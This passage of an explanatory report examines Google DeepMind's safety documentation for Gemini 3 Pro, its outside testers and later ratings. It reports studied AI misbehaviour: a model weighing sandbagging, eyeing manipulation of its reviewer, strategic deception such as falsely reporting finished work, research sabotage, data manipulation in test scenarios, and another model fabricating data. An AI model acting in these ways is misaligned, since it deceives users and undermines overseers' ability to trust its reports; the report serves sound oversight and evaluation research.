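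The limit to tasks "where reasoning is necessary" matters because, on an easy question, a model may reach the answer at once and write the explanation afterward. The one full chain of thought that Google printed is about such a question, which asks how many of five animals, including a penguin and a tiger, are better at swimming than flying. It is readable, but it provides little evidence about faithfulness because Gemini 3 Pro hardly needed to reason to find the answer.

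Research since the launch gives more reason for caution. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps influenced a model's answer, then tried to identify the influential steps from the text alone. This worked reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. If Google followed the published method, its two percentages come entirely from correct answers.

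### How Google trained the model's thoughts

A company can accidentally make a model's chain of thought less reliable. If it rewards the model for thoughts that look harmless, the model may learn to write such thoughts while still misbehaving. Google DeepMind disclosed a fair amount about how it handled this risk. It first trained Gemini 3 Pro on thoughts from other reasoning models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, with a penalty for long thoughts. "With some minor exceptions", Google calculated all other rewards without looking at the thoughts.

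The report did not describe the exceptions. Mowshowitz summarized this passage as Google saying it was doing nothing that might make the reasoning harder to read. That is too generous, given the exceptions and the length penalty. But he correctly added that readable reasoning may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

Length penalties save money by shortening a model's thoughts, but the model may then leave out steps a monitor needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On a set of hard science questions, the combined grade for the legibility and coverage of its thoughts fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. Google saw no such fall in Gemini 3 Pro, so its penalty may have been milder, or something else in the training may have offset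 the effect.

Anwar and colleagues also recovered 56% of the loss on those questions, while keeping 80% of the savings in length, through further training that rewarded thoughts for being informative about the answer. A company that finds its model's thoughts getting worse therefore has options besides accepting long ones.

### Did the model know it was in a test?

A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it to avoid being classed as dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area, and its staff also read transcripts by hand for AI research and misalignment. They found no sandbagging, but in "a number of" transcripts Gemini 3 Pro identified its environment as artificial.

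Google deserves credit for publishing examples of the model's reasoning. In one, the model wrote that its task was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". In another, it described an email's impossible timestamp as a probable "simulation artifact" and continued without mentioning it. During a stealth challenge, its reasoning raised the possibility that its reviewer was a language model it could manipulate.

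One example comes close to sandbagging. Gemini 3 Pro had already raised suspicion twice in a stealth challenge, and another mistake would end the run. It considered whether to "'sandbag' and just finish the primary tasks", then decided to keep pursuing its secret goal. Google was right not to count this as sandbagging, because the model rejected the idea and was considering how to avoid getting caught within the scenario, not how to hide its abilities from Google.

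An obvious weakness of the check is that it relies mostly on what the model writes. If Gemini 3 Pro underperformed on purpose without saying so in its thoughts, its transcripts could look like those of a model that lacked the ability. Google also did not say how many transcripts its staff read or what share of them showed awareness of being tested.

Even so, widespread sandbagging seems unlikely. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges and set off an alert, and a model sandbagging to look harmless would presumably have solved fewer.

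Google also searched briefly through the model's output from training. It found at least one case in which the model suspected a test, this time of whether it remembered an instruction from the start of a long conversation. When a situation seemed contradictory or impossible, the model's output sometimes became oddly emotional. In one case it wrote "My trust in reality is fading" and added a table-flipping emoticon. Google concluded from the search that a model that is aware of oversight during training may be more likely to sandbag.

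### Later research on tests that look like games

Google's launch checks looked for awareness of being tested that makes a model hold back. In *Models may behave worse when eval aware* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that such awareness can also make Gemini behave worse. The team gave Gemini three public tests that tempt a model to cheat, falsify data or blackmail someone. In the runs where its thoughts clearly showed that it considered the scenario fake, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

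When Gemini thought a scenario was fake, it behaved better if it suspected a trap or a safety test and worse if it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role. In one run, it called the scenario "a classic AI ethics test" but still manipulated the data, expressing delight at what it took to be a clever puzzle.

The team chose these tests because Gemini had done strikingly badly on them, so the results do not show how it behaves in general. The team also has no direct evidence that the model's beliefs caused its behavior. But the finding makes any test of this kind harder to interpret. Gemini may do something terrible in an artificial scenario only because it is playing along, or behave well only because it has spotted the test.

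A second Google DeepMind study, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), measured sabotage more broadly by running Gemini models as agents in 17 simulated jobs that gave them some incentive to sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call "overeagerness", in which a model plays a role or pursues its goal too zealously. When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave, the rate usually fell close to zero.

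Together, these results suggest that Gemini misbehaves most when a situation looks like a game, and much less when it looks like ordinary work. That is encouraging for most real uses, but the occasional real job looks like a puzzle, and a model that treats it as a game could do serious damage.

Lindner and colleagues also came closer to answering Mowshowitz's objection than the launch tests did. The stealth challenges measured how well Gemini 3 Pro could carry out a devious objective Google had given it. *Gram* measures how often Gemini models commit sabotage without being told to, which is much closer to what people mean by misalignment. At launch, Google relied on its outside testers for that kind of evidence.

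### Safeguards without test results

The FSF report ends with the measures meant to keep Gemini 3 Pro from doing harm. Google DeepMind says the model should refuse anything that would concretely help an attack, but may give abstract or textbook information. In cybersecurity, for instance, it can analyze a publicly known flaw or discuss how to write safer code. It can also answer general questions about attack methods if the information is easy to find and the user has no specific target. The policy is sensible, but Google does not say how often the model follows it.

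Google also lists several defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read. They include filters that look for such instructions, removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. Google gives no figure for how many attacks get through.

Google also published no results from its red teams' attempts to jailbreak the model. Mowshowitz wrote that "Google is not telling" whether the safeguards work. He added that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, had broken them right away, as happens with every new model. No published result shows that the protections against weapons misuse held, though one quick jailbreak is not enough to conclude that they failed.

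This matters most for cyberattacks, where the model had passed the alert threshold. Google wrote that it expected its cyber safeguards to "substantially reduce the risk posed". Version 3.0 of the framework gives examples of evidence for such a claim, including how often the protected model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks. Google DeepMind requires that evidence only for a model that has reached a CCL, so leaving it out broke no rule. But Google could have published the percentage of harmful requests that its safeguards blocked, since that figure would not have shown attackers how to get past them.

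Similarly, Google mentions access controls, physical security and rewards for people who report flaws as protections against theft, but does not say which of the framework's security levels these measures meet.

The safeguards section also contains almost nothing on protection against the model itself. Elsewhere in the FSF report, Google calls reading a model's thoughts "a central aspect" of the framework's approach to misalignment. Yet the safeguards section mentions no system that monitors Gemini 3 Pro's thoughts, either in Google's products or inside the company, and the framework does not require one.

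## The outside testers: who was named, what they did and what can be checked

Google published two accounts of the outside testing on launch day. In the launch post, Hassabis and colleagues said that UK AISI had early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode made independent assessments. In the FSF report, Google DeepMind described what outsiders had found in each risk area, but credited the tests to "third party evaluator(s)". The only outside group it named there was Panoplia Laboratories, whose laboratory trial used older models. Google has not said which of the groups named in the launch post produced which findings.

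Google named an AI security institute among its outside testers in the product announcement but not in either safety document, so the testers' names are easy to miss. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thought Google had not named its testers, could not understand why, and hoped they might include AI security institutes.

### Who the testers were

UK AISI is the only government body of the four. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. In the launch post, Google mentions "early access to bodies like the UK AISI" but doesn't say how early the access was, what the institute tested or what it found. Any access before launch was progress, because TIME reported that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

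Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to its web page *Scheming research*, it also tests frontier models before release. Dreadnode is a security company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses and measures how well AI models can hack. Google called Vaultis, like the other two, an industry expert but did not say in what field.

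Google had given TIME the same three names for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Isaac and Larter repeated them in December 2025, so the three look like regular testers. Google did not present the list as complete on any of these occasions, so there may be others.

### What they found

The table brings together the outside results that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Area | What the testers did | What they found |
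|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Red teaming based on attack scenarios | May save time for trained people; little use to others, and sometimes a hindrance |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" misuse potential, the second-lowest of four grades; answers not complete or actionable enough for significant uplift |
| Cyberattacks | Realistic tasks, loosely based on standard lists of attackers' methods | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering; weaker on hard tasks |
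| Manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on extremism, harm to democracy and similar topics | A low rate of "overtly harmful" answers |
| Sabotage of AI research | A suite of tests of whether the model could damage research it was working on | Better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently successful at complex, multi-step sabotage |
| Deception | Situations where the model could gain something by deceiving, scheming or sabotaging | A "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances |

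Most of this is reassuring, but the last two rows are worrying. Google said the results on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research agreed with its own.

The sabotage tests considered whether a scheming model that a company uses for AI research could secretly damage the next model. The testers thought Gemini 3 Pro probably could not cause a catastrophe this way by itself. Google's experts agreed, because the model could not yet reliably carry out complex sabotage from start to finish.

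Google published no success rates, so "better than earlier models" could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 5% to 50%. It also treated unreliability differently here than in its hacking tests, where it counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 75 attempts. The difference is fairly reasonable, because a model that fails at most sabotage attempts will probably get caught, but that depends on how closely the company monitors its models, which Google did not describe.

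The deception finding is the most serious result in the table and one of the vaguest. Google used the term strategic deception to mean deceiving a user or developer about what the model had done. An example would be an AI agent that is asked to check 1,000 invoices, checks 200 and reports that all 1,000 were fine. Google's experts thought deceptive behavior could occur in rare situations when people use the model as an agent, and described the possible consequences as "user experience impacts". They judged severe harm "very unlikely" because Gemini 3 Pro was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness".

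That is a reasonable argument against a long, hidden plot, but it is less reassuring about the invoices, because a clumsy lie still works if nobody checks. Barrett and colleagues, the outside reviewers of Google's earlier safety argument, also doubted that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm.

Google also gave no rate and did not describe the circumstances, so "limited" qualifies "substantial" by an unknown amount. The description would fit a model that deceived people in most runs of two scenarios out of fifty, or one that deceived them in a quarter of the runs of twenty scenarios.

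Google also wrote that it had considered whether the outside tests revealed deficiencies in its risk assessment, and concluded that the tests "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". That conclusion is reasonable if the approach includes hiring outside testers, but those testers found that the model sometimes deceived people by inclination, which Google's own misalignment tests were not designed to detect.

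### Which tester found what

Matching the names to the findings requires inference. Apollo is the most likely source of the deception result, and probably of the sabotage result, because it usually tests for both. Its summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 covers "strategic deception, in-context scheming, and sabotage capabilities" and concludes that the model is unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. Google's summary of the outside work on Gemini 3 Pro uses very similar language.

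Dreadnode's specialty suggests that it worked on the cyberattack tests. UK AISI could have worked on almost anything in the table except perhaps manipulation, since it has tested other companies' models for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment. There is no good basis for assigning any of the tests to Vaultis. Any of the results could also have come from a group that Google didn't name.

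Because Google didn't say which tester made which finding, a reader who doubts a finding doesn't know whom to ask. If Google had written that Apollo found the deception, a journalist could have asked Apollo whether "limited circumstances" was a fair summary. Confidentiality is a weak excuse for the omission because the testers' names were already public, though some testers may have asked Google not to credit them with particular results.

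### What a reader can check

Google published the outside results on launch day, so the testers must have finished that work before the public got the model. Google also says the results informed its decision on whether the model had reached a CCL. Commitment I of the Seoul commitments calls for this, and Google probably did not do this for the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There is more doubt about which version was tested. Like Google in some of its own tests, the outside testers used a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's assurance that the final version was not materially more capable is adequate for the weapons and hacking results, but less so for deception, which depends on what a model tends to do. Further training could make a model more or less honest without making it more capable.

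Google's launch documents don't say how long the testers had, what kind of access they got, whether Google paid them or whether they could publish. More is known about the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, thanks to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. It used Google's technical report and the company's answers to a survey:

- The longest continuous access was between three and five weeks.
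- Testers could use the model with its safety filters off, and could send it more requests than ordinary customers could, up to a cap.
- Google did not log what they typed or what the model answered, though some testers agreed to share this.
- Google paid them for their time.

Turning off the filters is useful, but the model had still been trained to refuse harmful requests. A tester who asks such a model about nerve agents may learn how well it refuses rather than how much it knows. Some of OpenAI's testers got a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which lacked that training. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which Google has signed, lists access to the version with the fewest safeguards as an example of adequate access for outside evaluators.

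Accounts differ on who wrote up the outside testers' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Google's experts received the testers' analyses and raw data, rated the severity of the problems and wrote reports internally. But in answers published in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google said that the testers' reports "were written independently of Google DeepMind" and that its own experts were available to discuss the methods and findings. Both accounts can be true if the testers wrote reports for Google and Google then wrote its own, but in either case the public got Google's version.

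Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores companies on transparency, gave Google zero out of one for disclosing who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment, and another zero for disclosing how many parties Google had contracted to evaluate risks. To earn the first point, a company has to name its testers and state the terms of the work, including any payment and any control over the final results. Gemini 3 Pro's launch post would have met part of that standard.

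Nothing as detailed seems to exist for Gemini 3 Pro. The nearest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and draws heavily on the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report. The index says payment from developers, including Google DeepMind, limits the independence of outside testing.

Paying testers creates a conflict of interest, but few could work for free. The Future of Life Institute describes a sensible Illinois law that will require large AI companies there to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The companies may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and they must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. By that standard, the bigger gap in Google's arrangements is that nobody outside Google and the testers has seen the testers' reports.

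An audit would also check the tests Google ran itself. The outside testers ran their own tests and, as far as anyone has said, did not check Google's, so no outsider has confirmed that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges. Google is not unusual in this. The Future of Life Institute looked at nine AI companies for an independent review of the company's own safety evaluations and found no mention of one at any of them.

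### How OpenAI and Anthropic credited their testers

OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a major model in the months before Gemini 3 Pro. The table uses Google's launch documents for Gemini 3 Pro and the Future of Life Institute's findings for the other two models.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers named | Four, in the launch post only | Nine | Two |
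| Named testers matched to subjects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Version tested | "Similar earlier version" | Early versions and final candidates | Early versions |
| Longest access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Could testers publish? | Not stated | Yes, but work done before release needed approval | Yes, after company review |

OpenAI's disclosure was the fullest. Its nine outside testers included METR, which tested whether GPT-5 could automate AI research and published its own full report; SecureBio, which tested for biological risks; the British institute; and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI has also described some of its work with the two government bodies, including joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

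When a company names its testers, they can confirm the work. Irregular, a cybersecurity firm formerly called Pattern Labs, says in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that OpenAI cites the firm's evaluations in the documents for GPT-5 and two earlier models. Irregular's account matches OpenAI's, but even this small check isn't possible for the cyberattack results in Google's FSF report.

Anthropic named UK AISI and Apollo as outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both looked at misalignment. It has also named the US National Nuclear Security Administration as the body that assesses its models for nuclear risks. Nuclear weapons are about the most sensitive subject in the field, so if Anthropic can name its tester there, Google could probably name its testers too or explain why not.

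OpenAI and Anthropic both placed limits on their outside testers. OpenAI had the final say over which excerpts from the testers' reports went into its system card, and Anthropic could ask for redactions. The outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI's own staff were using the model widely. Google may well have given some testers more time than OpenAI did, if it kept the terms it used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some companies disclosed less than Google. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 but did not name them, and the institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4.

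### What the testers have said themselves

Apollo keeps a public list of its contributions to companies' system cards, with a short summary of each finding. As of August 2026, none of the list's 16 entries was for a Gemini model. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta.

The claim that Apollo assessed Gemini 3 Pro therefore rests on Google's word. Apollo may still have tested the model. The list covers work that appeared in system cards, and Google's model card does not mention outside testing. Most likely, Google did not publish Apollo's work under Apollo's name, so there was nothing to list.

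In an entry on the list dated the day Gemini 3 Pro launched, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes made up data, pretended to have finished a task, broke rules or denied what it had done earlier. It also judged that the model probably could not cause catastrophic harm through scheming. The overall verdict is much like the one on Gemini 3 Pro, but here readers learn what the deception consisted of, so a developer who plans to give the model a long task knows to check whether it finished.

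Naming testers can also let readers learn when one declines to give an assessment. In February 2026, Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6 and said so publicly. If one of Google's unnamed testers had also declined, readers of the FSF report would have had no way to know.

UK AISI also publishes findings about named models, including some that are unwelcome to the company. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Google has not attributed any finding about Gemini 3 Pro to the institute.

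Testers need time to write careful reports, but the commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter suggested that on launch day they could at least confirm the basic facts and say that they had found nothing alarming enough to stop the release. A paragraph from each tester would be enough. This would be little trouble for Google unless a tester disagreed with its summary, and readers would want to know about any such disagreement.

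### The December agreement with UK AISI

On 11 December 2025, three weeks after the launch, Google DeepMind announced a new agreement with UK AISI, mainly about research. Isaac and Larter described it as broadening the partnership "from testing to include wider, more foundational, research", and listed three subjects: monitoring a model's chain of thought, AI's effects on people's emotional wellbeing, and its effects on the economy.

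Under the agreement, Google DeepMind shares models, data and ideas with UK AISI, and the two publish joint reports. The announcement includes no commitment to give UK AISI every new model before release or to publish its test results. The testing that began in 2023 continues alongside the research, on terms that Google has not made public. Those terms evidently allowed Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before UK AISI had seen it.

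Google tried a more ambitious test in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment. They could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Google could not see their prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents a company from training its next model on the test questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

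Google named all four of its partners in this pilot, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute. One of them, OpenMined, has given its own account in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, reporting that Google could not see the model's responses either. That is a big change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the testers gave Google their raw data and Google's staff rated the severity of the problems. But the pilot used one of Google's lighter models, and Google did not commit to using the method before releasing its most capable ones.

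## How outside readers rated the documents

Outside readers credited Google with publishing the Gemini 3 Pro documents on time but were less happy with how much the documents contained. Several ratings from the same period can be mistaken for ratings of the documents, but the Center for AI Safety rated the model's behavior, and the December 2025 ratings from Stanford and the Future of Life Institute covered an older Gemini.

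### Mowshowitz's review

Mowshowitz reviewed the model card and the FSF report in his newsletter soon after the launch. He did not believe that Gemini 3 Pro posed a frontier safety problem, meaning the kind of catastrophic risk the FSF report covers, or that Google had made a mistake by releasing it. He called it "an excellent model" and was considering making it his main one.

He was much harder on the documents. He found the FSF report "highly frustrating to read" because Google repeatedly withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He also complained that there were no reports from the outside testers, and he asked Google to do better on both disclosure and safety.

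Mowshowitz could accept Google's conclusion while rejecting the way Google supported it because he didn't have to rely on the documents alone. He had used the model himself and follows its rivals closely. A hospital or a government department deciding whether to trust Gemini 3 Pro would usually have less to go on.

Mowshowitz also thought the model behaved badly in ordinary use. He called it "seriously misaligned in many ways", meaning that it did whatever its training had rewarded. It made things up, flattered people and gave them the answers they seemed likely to want. None of that would bring a model near a CCL, so the FSF report could be right about severe risks and still leave out the problem most users would notice.

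His remark that Google's information and presentation were "importantly worse" than Anthropic's and OpenAI's was about the table of everyday content safety results, not the three companies' documents as a whole.

The newsletter commenter who thought Google had not named its outside testers did credit the company with publishing its safety results at the same time as the model.

### Ninth on a risk index

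The worst numbers for Gemini 3 Pro came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that tested the model itself. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a dashboard that ranks models by ability and by risk. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on text and vision but ninth on the Risk Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a week after Gemini 3 Pro, was safest, scoring 33.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

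Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, wrote that Gemini was worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on "jailbreaks, bioweapons assistance, overconfidence, deception, agentic harm". Mowshowitz quoted him and agreed that Gemini was relatively unsafe for practical use.

The index is the average of six tests.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | How useful the model is on biology questions that could serve either research or weapons |
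| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model resists jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | How overconfident the model is on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure gets the model to give deliberately false answers |
| Machiavelli | Whether the model schemes and deceives in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | How likely the model is to do intentional harm in text adventure games |

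If each test counts equally, a result 30 points worse on any one of them adds five points to the index. A model that is very overconfident on exam questions but refuses to discuss dangerous viruses could therefore score the same as one that isn't overconfident but answers every virology question, though most people would consider the second more dangerous.

The game-like tests may also make Gemini look worse than it is in ordinary work, because it tends to behave worse when it treats a scenario as a puzzle or role-play. Gemini's rivals played the same games, so this doesn't excuse the result, but it does make the result harder to apply to uses such as an assistant that handles email. The newsletter also gave Gemini 3 Pro's rank without its score, so the size of the gap is unclear.

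Ninth place in the Center for AI Safety's ranking is no evidence that Google hid anything, because the center did not grade Google's documents. A company's report can be full and honest, or thin, whether its model behaves well or badly.

Google reported in the model card that Gemini 3 Pro resisted jailbreaks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Hendrycks reported that it was easier to jailbreak than its competitors. Both can be true, so readers could not learn from Google's comparison with its own older model how Gemini 3 Pro compared with competitors.

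The result is also consistent with Google's conclusions about severe risk. The index mostly measures a model's behavior, including whether it refuses, lies or causes harm in a game, while the CCLs concern its capabilities. A model could answer many sensitive virology questions without giving a would-be attacker much more help than a web search would.

The newsletter itself blurred this distinction when it described Google's report as acknowledging "risky behaviors" in areas such as cybersecurity. But Google had reported on the model's skill, finding that it was good at hacking challenges when told to attempt them.

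### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) graded 13 companies on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 items. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Google was in a middle group of seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that averaged 36. Its score had fallen 6 points since 2024, compared with 5 for Anthropic, 14 for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. The researchers had rewritten much of the index in between, so the drop may partly reflect harder questions. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but the researchers say they had finalized all the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

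The index covers far more than safety. Companies can lose points for not disclosing how much water they used in training, how they pay the people who write training data, or how they organize their staff. Google's total score therefore gives little idea of how good its safety documents were.

Stanford CRFM gave Google three out of ten points on the ten items that cover risks and the measures against them. Google earned the points for listing the risks it considers, listing its safeguards and describing how it protects its models from theft.

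Google got no credit from Stanford for its risk evaluations because it had not published precise results for most of the risks on its own list. It had reported on the severe risks, but for harmful content it gave only scores that combined categories such as hate speech and harassment. It also got no credit for showing whether its safeguards work, because it had compared one model with the next, while Stanford wanted results for the same model with and without the safeguards.

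Elsewhere, the grading was rather generous. Google earned a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, although it had not published the test score that triggers its cyberattack alert.

These scores are all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Stanford CRFM's criteria are public, which allows a rough guess at how the Gemini 3 Pro documents would have scored. They might have gained a point for explaining how Google gets its training data. Google lost that point for 2.5 Pro partly because it introduced its list of sources with "for example", which left it unclear whether the list was complete. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists almost exactly the kinds of source that Stanford asks about.

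The new documents would probably have scored zero again on risk evaluations and safeguards. Google still reported only one overall change in text safety instead of a result for each kind of harmful content, and it still published no safeguard tests.

In the answers it wrote for the index, Google gave its fullest explanation of why it withholds information. It argued that detailed lists of training data could help attackers tamper with that data. It also said figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods.

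Those are decent reasons to keep those facts private, but they don't explain the missing safety rates, which nobody could use to poison the training data or copy the model.

Google was more forthcoming about the failures in its content tests. It told Stanford CRFM that Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. This detail helps readers judge whether the failures really were minor without giving attackers anything useful.

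### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute collects public documents and survey answers for its AI Safety Index and gives them to a panel of experts. The panelists assign letter grades in six areas, weighing individual items as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades.

The table shows Google's grades in two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025 and July 2026.

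| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date for evidence | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Did the panel have Gemini 3 Pro material? | No | Yes, together with material on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Overall grade | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | C- | C- |
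| Information sharing | C | B- |

The December edition came out two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, but the institute noted that the grades, including the C, did not reflect the new model. It had stopped collecting evidence ten days before the launch, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was still Google's flagship.

The July 2026 edition comes closest to a formal grade for the Gemini 3 Pro documents. The panel saw material from the FSF report because the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to that report for test details.

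The most relevant grade is for risk assessment, which covers a company's own tests and its use of outsiders. Google got a C+ in both editions, while Anthropic and OpenAI fell from a B to a C+, matching Google. In its written summary, the Future of Life Institute ranked Google slightly behind those two on the detail in its model cards and far ahead of the other six companies. That seems about right, given that DeepSeek and Mistral have almost no such tests.

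The fuller documents probably don't explain the rise in information sharing from C to B-. That area mostly covers other things, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, signs voluntary codes, reports serious incidents and supports regulation. Google's overall score also made its largest recent gain before Gemini 3 Pro existed, from 1.76 in the July 2025 edition to 2.08 in December. At the time, the Future of Life Institute credited Google with completing the institute's survey and sharing details of its whistleblower policy.

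In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed the coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use in Google's safety framework as progress, but Google's grade for frameworks fell. The panel thought Google had backed away from earlier commitments to pause development, and it wanted measurable thresholds and an independent audit. The panel also could not tell which body inside Google could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

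The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. A C+ for risk assessment therefore doesn't mean that anyone confirmed Google's conclusions about Gemini 3 Pro. The panel and the list of items also changed between editions, so the fall from 2.08 to 2.01 means very little.

Some people will also discount the grades because of who awards them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panelists share its concerns. That could easily make the grades harsher, but it matters less when comparing companies, since the same panel graded all nine and put Google third.

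The grades are also not entirely independent of the Risk Index, because the institute uses the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks as one of its nine items on current harms. If a model does badly on those benchmarks, its maker may score lower in both ratings.

### How the rivals' documents compare

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Apollo specified the kinds of deception it had found in OpenAI's model, but Google's summary of the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro did not include that kind of detail.

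According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.5 had a tendency toward dishonesty, some awareness of being tested, and some vulnerability to certain kinds of jailbreak. Google also admitted that jailbreaks remained a problem for Gemini 3 Pro, and it published examples of the model recognizing tests. The two companies were therefore closer in frankness than Mowshowitz's complaints might suggest.

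The evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its panel in 2026 allows a more detailed comparison, though with newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows how many pages the institute cited for each risk. Google's figures are for the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report.

| Subject | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 4 (includes radiological and nuclear) | 8 | 11 |
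| Cyberattacks | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| AI research | 3 | 4 | 19 |

Google's report has the fewest pages on all three subjects, though page counts are a crude measure and stronger models may need longer documents. On AI research, Google's section is only a page shorter than OpenAI's, while Anthropic's is much longer than both.

Google's use of numbers varies by subject. It reported its hacking result as an absolute score, 11 of 12 hard challenges, just as Anthropic reported 96% for Opus 4.7 on a public set of hacking problems. Google falls behind on weapons, where it described the answers to its open-ended questions in words. OpenAI compared results on some of its biology tests with the performance of human experts, which helps readers who don't know much biology interpret the scores. On one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, for instance, a scientist who did better than 80% of the experts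 would score 36.4%.

Rivals also disclosed more about safeguards. OpenAI described tests of its protections against biological misuse and offered rewards to people who could break them. Meta went further with its Muse Spark model, which it judged high-risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, so readers can see how much depends on the safeguards. Google made no such comparison for Gemini 3 Pro, although it had less need to, since it had judged the model to be below the weapons alert threshold even without safeguards.

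The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had run some dangerous-capability tests on versions of their models with refusals removed or reduced. It listed no such version for Google, so refusals may have hidden some of the model's capabilities in Google's tests. Google looked for signs that the model was performing below its ability, but testing a version without refusals would have been a more direct check.

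Google's documents are the strongest of the three on manipulation. The institute found no manipulation tests in OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on two invented campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and the other to divide the public. Google measured whether its model could change people's minds in a study with 610 participants. The missing baselines make that study hard to interpret, but neither rival's document reported a comparable experiment on people.

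## The safety documents for later Gemini models, December 2025 to October 2026

Google kept publishing model cards after Gemini 3 Pro but did not publish another FSF report for nine months. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows what Google published for its main releases in the year after Gemini 3 Pro.

| Release | Date on the document | New tests for severe risks | Separate full report |
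|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | None; relied on Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| Deep Think upgrade | No document at release (February 2026) | Yes, published later with Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Yes, summarized in the card | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Cyberattacks only; otherwise relied on 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Cyberattacks only; otherwise relied on 3.1 Pro | No |
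| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Yes, summarized in the card | Yes |
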